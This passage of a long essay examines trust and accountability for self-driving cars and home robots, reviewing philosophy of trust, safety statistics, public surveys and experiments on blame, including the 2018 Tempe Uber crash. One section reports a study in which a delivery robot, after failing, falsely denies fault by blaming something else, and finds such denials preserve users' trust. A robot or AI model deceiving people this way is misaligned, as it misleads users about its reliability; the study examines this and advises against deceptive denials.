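The debate over whether people can trust a machine draws heavily on Baier's 1986 paper. She describes trust roughly as accepting that others could harm you while not expecting them to. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Similarly, a robot vacuum that misses the bedroom may disappoint its owner but does not betray them.

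Ryan applies the distinction to artificial intelligence. He accepts that people can have confidence in a machine, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But he argues that it cannot betray them, because it doesn't act from goodwill or a sense of obligation, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. He discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines ordering "Johnny-Bot", the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car, to go through a red light to get his wife to hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot could not have done otherwise.

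Ryan argues that people rely on a machine and can trust only the individuals and organisations behind it. A user of the auction site eBay relies on its algorithms but trusts the company to deal with fraudsters. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats talk of trusting a tool as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users. Ryan therefore criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI for seeking trustworthiness in the technology itself. He fears this will divert responsibility from companies. On this view, if nobody is responsible for a robot, people have nobody to trust, although they may still be happy to rely on it.

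The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is more permissive. He accepts that robots fail the usual tests for trust but thinks they can still support a "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust", because people experience them as something like social partners. He also doubts that trust is usually a choice, since it often grows out of living alongside others. Ryan calls such trust misplaced, but people may still feel it, and then an accountability gap would not lower trust. A family could grow fond of a humanoid whose maker has disclaimed all responsibility, and their trust would leave them with little protection if it harmed them.

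Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree with Ryan more directly. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they think a machine can acquire obligations from what its designers built it to do and from a history of doing it well. Goodwill adds to trustworthiness but is not essential. A robot built to carry pans would then have an obligation to hold on to them. Their account fits how people ordinarily talk about machines better than Ryan's does. But a robot that breaks its obligation cannot compensate the visitor it injures, so she needs a responsible person or company just as she would if Ryan were right.

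### Harms too rare to count

Accountability matters less where users can check a machine's performance for themselves. The owner of a robot vacuum can find out within a week whether it cleans the floor. But self-driving cars make deadly errors so rarely that no user could measure how often they happen. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be about e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *rn* reaches 3, after about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour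 would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that self-driving cars were somewhat safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

The calculation is now partly out of date. At the same nonstop pace, 3,600 cars, about the number Bloomberg estimates for Waymo's ten largest markets, would cover the distance in roughly four months, though real cars also have to charge and wait for passengers. Injury rates also become clear sooner than death rates, because injuries are far more common. But the 15 cars that London has approved for Uber and Wayve would take about 84 years to cover the same distance, and a company's older miles may be weaker evidence about its newest software. The first riders of a new service therefore cannot judge it by its record of fatal crashes, and one of the few relevant things they can find out is who would answer for a crash.

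Homes make the problem worse because they differ so much from one another. One home may have a gas hob, steep stairs and a crawling baby, while the next has none of these. Ten thousand robots that each worked an hour a day would accumulate 3.65 million hours in a year. Even if they had no accidents in that time, they could still be seriously dangerous in the few homes with that combination, and a family in one of those homes would be the first to discover the danger. Someone who must pay for an accident in any home has a reason to ask about such hazards.

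### Safety records, lifts and bias

A long enough safety record might make accountability unnecessary for trust. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust that rests only on past performance naïve because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is a weak assumption for software that changes every few months. Still, several hundred million miles of driving are better evidence of safety than any promise to pay for harm, and accountability adds less as the miles accumulate. It still helps keep the record complete, since a company that has to answer for its crashes finds it harder to leave them out.

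People rely on lifts without knowing who would be liable if one fell. Ryan uses the lift to illustrate reliance, because one that is out of order disappoints its passengers but does not betray them. Accountability may still support this reliance in the background, since building owners have legal duties, inspectors check the equipment, and passengers assume as much without knowing any names. Baier remarks that people notice trust as they notice air, only when it becomes scarce or polluted. The background explanation is plausible but hard to test, because no country keeps safe lifts while exempting everyone from liability for them. Perhaps people ride in lifts simply because lifts hardly ever fall. Either way, people can rely on a machine every day without knowing who is liable for it. If accountability affects the use of robotaxis, it probably does so most when the service is new or has just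 hurt someone.

An accountable maker can still build an unsafe machine. It may find that paying claims is cheaper than redesigning a robot's hand, and a rich company can pay claims promptly and still be careless. People who trust a machine only because its maker is accountable may therefore trust it too much. Most people would rather have a safe robot than compensation for an injury. Accountability has to supplement evidence about safety. Where there is hardly any such evidence, as with humanoids in homes, accountability can justify only cautious trust.

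Woods argues instead that much of the distrust is bias. He calls this bias against robots, algorithms and other non-human decision-makers "robophobia", and complains that people demand near perfection of machines while tolerating enormous risks from one another. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor stopped Uber's test programme, but he announced no special measures in response to the 1,010 deaths that year in the state's crashes with human drivers. Woods considers seven explanations for such reactions: fear of the unknown, opacity, loss of control, worry about jobs, disgust, hope for a perfect human decision and overconfidence in people. He doesn't consider a missing responsible party, so he has neither refuted that explanation nor shown that it is needed.

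Woods's Arizona comparison is weaker than it looks. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, whereas American drivers cover about 92 million for each death, so one death was a sign of a possible safety problem as well as a news story. In another of his examples, a passenger gets into a stranger's car without hesitation but pauses when a ride-hailing app sends a car with no driver. Woods attributes the pause to distrust of machines, because the app company has a strong reason in both cases not to endanger its customers. But that reason is strong only if the company suffers when its cars crash, and an accountability gap makes that uncertain. A human driver also has his own reasons to avoid a crash, since he would be hurt in it and could lose his licence.

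Woods accepts that there are some good reasons for wariness, such as risks that fall mainly on one group, or owners who gain too much power with too little accountability. He thinks these reasons cannot justify the general hostility he describes, and some of that hostility surely is prejudice. Prejudice and worry about accountability lead to different predictions. If people simply dislike machines, naming a company that must pay for accidents and explain them should change little. If they are worried about accountability, naming such a company should raise their trust even when the car and its safety record stay the same.

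## What surveys and experiments show about responsibility and trust

In February 2026, the polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that 71 per cent would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43 per cent who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7 per cent would be very or extremely comfortable. These answers measure acceptance but not the reasons behind it. Some people may fear a crash, some may dislike having no control, and some may doubt that anyone would pay if the car hurt them.

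Only 5 per cent of respondents had ever ridden in a driverless car. Of those riders, 40 per cent were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, compared with 5 per cent of people who had never tried it. People who already liked the idea were probably the first to try it, so the gap doesn't prove that a ride makes people more comfortable.

The car-market company Cox Automotive came closer to measuring a change of mind by asking riders how the ride had affected their opinion of the cars. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 83 per cent had a better opinion afterwards. These riders had chosen to ride too, and Cox's sample looks odd. About one in five respondents had been in a robotaxi, four times Pew's share. One in five American adults would be more than 50 million people, but Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week, or 26 million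 a year, many of them to regular customers. Either Cox reached an unusually keen group or some respondents counted rides that weren't driverless.

Unease about riding in a self-driving car varies between countries. The table adds up the answers that Auto Express printed from YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

| Country | Comfortable | Don't know | Uncomfortable |
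|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 12% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 6% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 9% | 61% |
| Italy | 28% | 12% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 10% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 9% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 7% | 73% |

Poland is almost as evenly divided as Singapore, which Auto Express calls the outlier. YouGov's figure for uncomfortable Americans is eight points below Pew's, probably because the two pollsters offered different answer choices. Small gaps between countries therefore mean little, but the 29-point gap between Singapore and Britain is harder to dismiss.

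People may also accept a machine that frightens them. The polling company Russian Field questioned 1,800 Russians in early November 2026. Kommersant's *Беспилотное такси — страшно интересно* reports that 46 per cent would ride in a driverless taxi and 60 per cent feared that artificial intelligence could escape human control. So at least 6 per cent held both views.

### Trust and the crash record

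Americans have not warmed to robotaxis, despite evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do. Researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would have produced. Waymo was involved in both studies, and both predate this year's recall and freeway ban. Still, Swiss Re has its own reason to get the figure right, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk.

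Waymo's record doesn't show how safe its competitors' cars are. The campaign group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, or SAVE-US, counts at least 14 reported crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. That is about one crash every 57,000 miles, but comparing this rate with Waymo's injury figures would require knowing how serious the crashes were and who caused them.

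American drivers grew warier of self-driving cars while Waymo was building up its record. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed about 2,000 people each year from 2019 to 2025. The share of drivers who trusted Level 4 and Level 5 systems to make a crash less likely fell, as did the share who felt comfortable with the idea of a fully automated taxi. Trust in Level 2 driver assistance rose. In 2025, 80.6 per cent were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 system would malfunction, compared with 47.2 per cent for Level 2.

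The foundation suspects that news coverage has shaped these opinions, such as reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through active police scenes. This is plausible because 95 per cent of adults have never ridden in one, and the crashes that robotaxis avoid seldom make the news. But opinion has not moved the same way on every question. AAA, the motoring organisation that set up the foundation, found that 13 per cent of drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle in early 2025, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). The rise could be partly chance, and six in ten drivers were still afraid.

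The foundation also compared the answers of 316 drivers who responded both early and late in the period. Of those who first wanted a Level 4 or Level 5 car, 57 per cent later preferred less automation, while about half of those who first wanted little or no automation later preferred more. Each group had only a few dozen people. Most who changed their minds chose Level 2 or Level 3, which still need a driver.

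SAVE-US's poll of three Texan cities suggests that people may judge self-driving car companies separately. In Austin 36 per cent thought autonomous vehicles were safe, compared with 25 per cent in Dallas and 22 per cent in Houston. Yet Austin also had the largest share of people, 73 per cent, who wanted Texas to revoke Tesla's authorisation until the company could show that its service was safe. People there may have learned to distinguish between operators. SAVE-US campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of questions may have influenced the answers.

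### Who pays, and who would buy

In the same poll, between 72 and 79 per cent backed mandatory fines for companies whose technology malfunctions, and at least 80 per cent wanted companies to report every collision. Similarly, in a national poll that Tech Brew (2021) published, 75 per cent of Americans wanted more clarity about who is legally responsible after a crash. These people want accountability, but they wouldn't necessarily trust the machines more if they got it. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a fine, and some may support one because they already distrust the companies.

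Surveys are more informative when they ask people what they would do if they were liable themselves. In a consumer survey reported by The Shop, an American trade magazine, 35 per cent said they would not buy a vehicle with self-driving features if the driver were liable for a crash, while 20 per cent said this would not affect their decision. If their car already had the features, 41 per cent would rarely or never use them if they were liable. Driver liability would make 49 per cent more stressed but, surprisingly, 13 per cent less stressed. Perhaps this smaller group feels calmer when the rules are clear, or believes that drivers who have to pay will supervise more carefully.

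The 35 per cent figure comes from a question that mentions only the drawback. A shopper choosing a car would also weigh the price, comfort and insurance premium, and might buy it anyway. The question also doesn't describe an accountability gap, because the driver is a responsible party. The respondents were objecting to being held responsible themselves, which fits the worry about bearing the loss alone better than a wish to see someone held to account.

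*The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution* (Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo, 2023) reports a randomised experiment on whether a liability decision changes people's attitudes. The researchers gave 1,524 people in China a story about a fatal crash, modelled on Uber's 2018 crash in Arizona. In the story, a distracted driver and a malfunctioning automated system jointly cause the death. Respondents first chose how to divide the liability between the driver and the manufacturer, then read how the local authority had divided it. The researchers assigned the authority's decision at random.

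*Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles* (Liu, Du and Li, 2021) gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey. The driver could bear all, most, half, a smaller part or none of the liability, and the manufacturer bore the rest. Slightly more than half of the respondents wanted the driver to bear all or most of it. After reading the authority's decision, respondents rated how fair it was, how acceptable the crash was and how much they trusted automated vehicles, and said whether they intended to buy one.

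Paschalidis and colleagues found that the intention to buy fell when the authority put more liability on the driver than the respondent thought right, but did not change significantly when it put less. Financial motives alone don't easily explain the second result, because the buyer will be the driver and should find the car more attractive when the driver bears less liability. A shortage of data is an unlikely reason for the missing effect, since respondents who wanted the driver to bear most of the liability had a good chance of reading a decision that assigned the driver less.

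A sense of unfairness could explain this, since a buyer may welcome escaping liability but also think the decision unjust to the manufacturer, and the two reactions could roughly cancel out. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, a mismatch in either direction lowered people's ratings, including trust and intention to buy, although excessive blame for the driver did more damage. The two analyses differ on whether sparing the driver does any harm, perhaps because Paschalidis and colleagues sorted people into groups by the direction of the mismatch, while Liu and colleagues also counted its size.

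Paschalidis and colleagues also examined three mediators, or intermediate steps, between the authority's decision and the intention to buy. In their statistical model, an overly harsh decision reduced trust, increased negative feelings and made the crash seem less acceptable, and each of these changes lowered the intention to buy. Randomly assigning the decisions supports the claim that they influenced the answers. It gives weaker support for the order of the steps, because respondents gave all their ratings after reading the decision, and someone annoyed by it might answer every question more negatively.

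Another weakness of the design is that the researchers randomized the authority's decision, but whether it seemed too harsh depended on what the respondent had wanted beforehand. If the five decisions were equally likely, a respondent who wanted the driver to bear nothing had a four in five chance of reading a harsher decision and no chance of reading a milder one, while the odds were reversed for a respondent who wanted the driver to bear everything. The people who found the decision too harsh therefore included many who already blamed the manufacturer, and they may already have liked automated cars less. An analysis has to adjust for these earlier opinions before it can attribute the whole difference to the decision.

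The experiment's greatest limitation for studying accountability gaps is that someone is liable for the death in all five versions. The experiment changes how liability is divided between the driver and the manufacturer, who together always bear all of it. The story also has a supervising driver, so it is a better model of driver assistance than of a robotaxi.

Intentions to buy are a poor measure of how a responsibility gap affects trust. A selfish buyer would rather have nobody liable than be liable himself, whereas a pedestrian would want almost anyone who can pay to be liable. To find out whether a gap lowers trust, an experimenter would have to describe the same car with the same safety record to everyone, vary whether the company, the driver or nobody has to pay for a crash and explain it, and question pedestrians as well as buyers.

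### Labels and good intentions

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy tested whether the philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance matters to ordinary users. They gave 478 online participants a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", attributed to experts. The participants then judged three stories about software that helps a driver with planning, parking or steering.

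Calling AI software "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made no detectable difference to how accountable or blameworthy people thought it was. On a five-point scale, accountability averaged 3.47 for "trustworthy" and 3.53 for "reliable". General trust and the intention to use such software did not differ detectably either. Dorsch and Deroy tested eight attitudes separately and found differences in two. People who had read about "trustworthy AI" thought the technology easier to learn and were more inclined to believe that it cares about human well-being.

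With eight independent tests at the usual threshold of one in twenty, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. The result on ease of learning only just passed the threshold (p = 0.048) and may be one. The result on caring was much stronger (p = 0.003), but, as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge, participants had read a definition saying that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. Every participant read one of the two labels, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than no label. The label also included no promise of money or an explanation, so it is more like the word "safe" on a robot's box than a maker's offer to pay for accidents.

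Descriptions of how a company behaves may matter more. Four linked studies of 3,937 people in the United States distinguished competence (the ability to drive well) from integrity (good intentions). Among 1,691 people, those who credited the car itself with good intentions were more willing to ride in one, and this rating predicted willingness almost as strongly as the car's perceived driving ability. The manufacturer's perceived good intentions added nothing to the prediction once the model included the other ratings. Many people evidently answer as if a car could have good intentions, though Ryan may be right that it cannot. The ratings of the car and its manufacturer also overlap, so answers about the car may partly reflect opinions about the company.

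The last of the four studies was an experiment with 938 people. Some read that a car or its manufacturer cared about passengers' safety, was open and transparent, and was concerned with the public interest. Others read that none of this was true. Support for policies that favour autonomous vehicles averaged 4.02 on a six-point scale after the favourable message and 3.77 after the unfavourable one. It made no significant difference whether the message described the car or the manufacturer.

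Openness is one part of accountability, but the messages combined it with kindness and public spirit, so nobody can tell which of them influenced people. A quarter of a point is also a small effect, considering that the unfavourable message described a secretive company that didn't care about safety. The favourable message also required no sacrifice from the company, unlike publishing its crash data.

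How a failure is handled also seems to affect trust. In experiments in Britain and Japan, participants watched animations of a cyber attack on a self-driving car. Their trust in the car and in the company responsible for it fell sharply, but the drop was smaller when the response to the attack was good.

### Apologies and denials by robots

*Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020) reports an experiment in which people played a timed game while robots advised them. The robot's behaviour and how human it seemed were the best predictors of whether players trusted and obeyed it. "Accountability" in the title refers to the human player, who may follow bad advice too readily. The experiment therefore concerns excessive reliance on robots more than who is responsible for what they do.

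*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared what a robot can say after a failure. Sixteen Americans each completed 60 rounds of an online hospital simulation. In each round, the participant either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it, and then did a counting task. When it worked alone, the robot succeeded three times out of four. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation that included the remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else, such as the room information. From the participants' choices, the researchers estimated whether each person's trust was high or low and how likely it was to change.

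| What happened | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial preserved high trust better than an apology did, but it never rebuilt low trust. Of the responses to a failure, the long explanation was the most likely to do so. Both versions of it mentioned people dealing with the fault, such as a staff member who had cleaned the robot's camera. This fits the idea that correction matters, but the chance of rebuilding trust was only 0.10, and a successful delivery was twice as likely to do it.

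These figures rest on very little data. If all sixteen people had sent the robot in every round, about 240 deliveries would have failed, or some 60 for each kind of message. The real number was lower because participants often steered the robot themselves. The apology was also at a disadvantage. It promised that the mistake would not happen again, but each round introduced a robot with a new name, so participants had no reason to expect to meet the same robot again.

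Preserving trust did not benefit the participants, at least by the game's scoring. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failure lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. With a success rate of 0.75, sending the robot alone earned on average 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering it. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time for sending it alone to match steering. Participants with high trust still sent it in every easy round and in 91 per cent of the hard ones. Steering takes effort that the points don't count, but a denial mostly kept people relying on a robot that performed too badly to justify that reliance.

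Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive. A false denial might also fail in a home. The participants could not check whether the room information had been wrong, but a family whose robot blames a visitor for a dropped pan can ask the visitor. The failed deliveries happened on a screen and hurt nobody, so the results may not carry over to a heavy humanoid in a kitchen.

### Control and jobs

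Much of the unease could come from loss of control rather than from concerns about accountability. In Tech Brew's poll, 59 per cent would feel at least somewhat safe in the driver's seat of a fully autonomous vehicle, but only 48 per cent would in the passenger seat, although the software would be the same. In Cox's survey, 61 per cent were uncomfortable with riding in a car without a human driver.

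HeadTopics' *Poll* reports that most people in a Toronto poll by Liaison Strategies, a Canadian polling firm, preferred a car with a driver to a Waymo, even when the Waymo was cheaper. When both cost 20 Canadian dollars and arrived at the same time, 71 per cent chose the driver and 15 per cent chose the Waymo. When the Waymo cost five dollars less, its share rose to 27 per cent, but nearly 60 per cent still chose the driver.

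These were imaginary rides in a city where Waymo does not yet offer any, and actual behaviour can look different. Waymo's weekly paid rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and December 2026, while most Americans were telling pollsters that they would be uncomfortable or afraid. A company can fill its cars with the willing minority in a few cities, so a poll of the whole population is a poor forecast of who will ride. Most of the experiments on liability also measured intentions rather than behaviour.

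Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, analysed the answers of 4,631 American adults in a Pew survey. About 85 per cent expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, and more than 62 per cent would probably or definitely not want to ride in one, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles on safety* (2026). Behram Wali, who led the study, concludes that willingness to ride is directly tied to fears about jobs and inequality, but fear for jobs may not be what keeps people out of the cars.

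Differences between groups complicate his conclusion. People with more education, higher incomes or more knowledge of the technology were more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality, but they were also more willing to ride. If worry about jobs were the main obstacle, they should have been the most reluctant. They may expect the losses to fall on other people. Lower-income and rural respondents were less willing to ride and also worried about the economic effects, so jobs may matter more to them.

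The share of people who worry about jobs also depends heavily on the question. More than 60 per cent of Britons told YouGov that driverless vehicles would have a negative effect on jobs, which Auto Express describes as their greatest concern. In a Liaison Strategies poll on people's main worry in Toronto, only 12 per cent chose lost work for taxi and Uber drivers, while 24 per cent chose the Canadian winter and 22 per cent chose the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. People can expect taxi drivers to lose their jobs and still worry more about how the cars will handle ice.

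The 71 per cent in Toronto who preferred a human driver could have done so because the driver can brake, earns a living from the fare, or can be blamed if the car hits a pedestrian. London's supervised robotaxis will not help distinguish these reasons either, since the driver on board can take the wheel and is also held responsible for a crash.

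## Whom people blame when a car or a robot does harm

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at about 40 miles an hour as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, but the car had a person at the wheel, as London's robotaxis do now. She was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver whose job was to monitor the software and take over in an emergency. Neither the software nor Vasquez braked in time.

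Most of the blame fell on Vasquez, the inattentive driver, although a software team and a test operator were also involved and each party could have blamed the others. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares this pattern to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

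### From the Tempe crash to the sentence

In the days after the crash, news sites and television channels replayed two clips from the car's cameras. One showed the road, and the other showed Vasquez glancing down at her lap, then looking up and gasping. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The chief said this before anyone outside Uber had examined the software in depth.

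The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings two months later. The software had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact but classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it calculated that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had switched off emergency braking while the software was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the safety driver to step in, but the system had no way to alert the driver. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber's software also disabled. According to Elish, that system would probably have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg.

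Police concluded that Vasquez had probably been streaming a television show on her phone. In its final report, the safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

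In 2019 a county prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. It sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

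The accountability gap in Tempe was only partial. Uber paid, federal investigators explained the crash, and one person received a sentence. But that person had the least say over how Uber built and staffed the car, and no manager or engineer faced charges.

### How the nearest human comes to absorb the blame

Elish finds the same pattern in aviation. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and handed the aircraft to two relatively inexperienced pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading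 became valid again and the warning came back.

American headlines focused on the pilots' confusion. Further down, some reports mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The pilots did make the fatal errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then forced them to do it in an emergency, with misleading alarms.

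Rules can reinforce the tendency to blame the human operator. American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's error is recorded. The same could happen with a Level 3 car that correctly prompts its driver to take over and crashes seconds later.

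Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. After the Tempe crash, the public saw Vasquez's face long before it could read about the braking software.

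When a robotaxi has no safety driver, people may blame someone else. Elish suggests that Google's early test cars, from the programme that became Waymo, may have shifted blame to the drivers who ran into them from behind. If the cars braked more cautiously than people expected, they helped to cause these crashes even when the other driver was formally at fault. The remote helper is the obvious candidate for blame for the dropped pan, but may have had only a camera picture and a delayed connection to work with. People might also blame the family for letting the visitor stand near the stove.

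### When a person and a machine both make mistakes

Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) tested it in five experiments, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Americans read about a car with two drivers, one who drives and another who monitors and can intervene. Either could be a person or a machine. A person supervising software is like a Tesla driver using Autopilot, while software supervising a person is closer to Toyota's Guardian, which can override the driver in an emergency.

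A pedestrian died in every story. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame each driver deserved and, in the first three experiments, how much each had caused the death. In some stories only the second driver erred, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. Participants then mainly blamed whoever had swerved, whether person or machine. In other stories both drivers erred, the first by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to intervene, and participants blamed the person more than the machine.

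| Experiment | Participants judging a person and a machine who share control | Story | Extra blame for the person, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 (all car types) | Written description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Written description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Imitation newspaper article | 2.6 |

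Participants also blamed the machine less when a person was present. In the first experiment, they gave a machine that was driving 57 points of blame when a person supervised it and 68 when another machine did, for the same mistake. In the second, they gave a fully automated car with no human driver 76 points.

Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when driver and car share the fault, and so to put too little pressure on them to improve. The effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. The fourth and fifth experiments used the same design, yet the extra blame fell from 10.7 points on a 100-point scale among online workers to 2.6 in the representative sample, which is a better guide to a jury. So small a difference is a weak basis for predicting verdicts.

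### When the machine drives alone

Results differ when either a person or a computer has full control of the car. For *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain six illustrated road situations, each with three endings ranging from a near miss to a crash with injuries. Half of the participants read that an experienced human with an impeccable safety record was driving, and the other half read the same about an advanced computer system.

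In five of the six situations, participants blamed the computer more than the human for the same manoeuvre, and they trusted it less afterwards. The extra blame appeared only after a collision, and people judged the two about equally after a near miss.

The sixth situation involved a stopped bus, with pedestrians stepping into the road. This time participants blamed the human driver more than the computer. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver to guess that passengers leaving a bus may cross the road, but expect a computer to be very good at reacting quickly to surprises. To test this, they recruited another 200 people and varied how predictable each accident was. In one version, a pedestrian stood facing the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the other, he stood with his back to the road and stepped backwards into it. Participants blamed the human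 more when the clues were strong and the computer more when they were weak. The effect was small, but it suggests that blame depends partly on who people think should have foreseen the accident, and not only on whether the driver is a machine.

Judges also treat self-driving cars more harshly than human-driven ones. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave short cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them American, at conferences for judges. In the first case, glare from a mirrored building blinds either a taxi's human driver or a self-driving taxi's sensors, and the taxi hits a jaywalking pedestrian who is glancing at her phone. The materials stated that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates. On average, judges assigned 52 per cent of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43 per cent to the human-driven one. In the three states involved,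 the pedestrian receives nothing if she bears more than half of the fault. She would have recovered some money from 67 per cent of the judges who considered the self-driving taxi and 51 per cent of the others.

Blaming a self-driving car more than a human driver may be justified. A driver dazzled for a moment is unlucky, but a fleet that cannot cope with glare may have a fault that its engineers should have found. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, so the judges only had to set compensation for pain and suffering. The injuries were the same, but the average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both groups. The difference in averages came mostly from the extremes, since fewer judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself and somewhat more awarded a million dollars or above. About a fifth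 of the judges gave no figure.

The human driver's name also affected blame. In Minnesota and Texas, judges assigned 39 per cent of the fault to a driver called Brad and 47 per cent to one called Bonnie, nearly as much as they assigned to the machine. Stereotypes about people, as well as about technology, can influence blame.

People may also blame the occupants of a driverless car. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants in China and South Korea. They compared how responsible participants held the owner of a fully automated car, a robotaxi passenger and an ordinary taxi passenger after each vehicle had injured a pedestrian in the same way. None of the three was driving, but participants held the occupants of the driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. This was true whether participants imagined themselves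 in the car or judged someone else, and even when the car was empty.

Participants thought these occupants should have foreseen what could happen if they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control. Matthias and others excuse users partly because users cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, but ordinary people seem to reason that anyone who chooses an unfamiliar machine should expect trouble. That reasoning is hard on robotaxi passengers, who may have chosen the car because its safety record is better than a cab driver's.

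A larger Korean experiment may help to separate prejudice from reasonable expectations. Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, registered a design in which South Koreans divide the fault and set compensation in six traffic accidents, and 6,200 people took part. Some of the autonomous cars avoid accidents better than people do, and others do so equally well. If participants blame only the better cars more than human drivers, they are probably holding those cars to a higher standard because they can do more. If they also blame the equally good cars more, prejudice becomes a better explanation. The team last updated the registry entry on 31 March 2026, the day the experiment ended, before results were available.

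### Blaming robots

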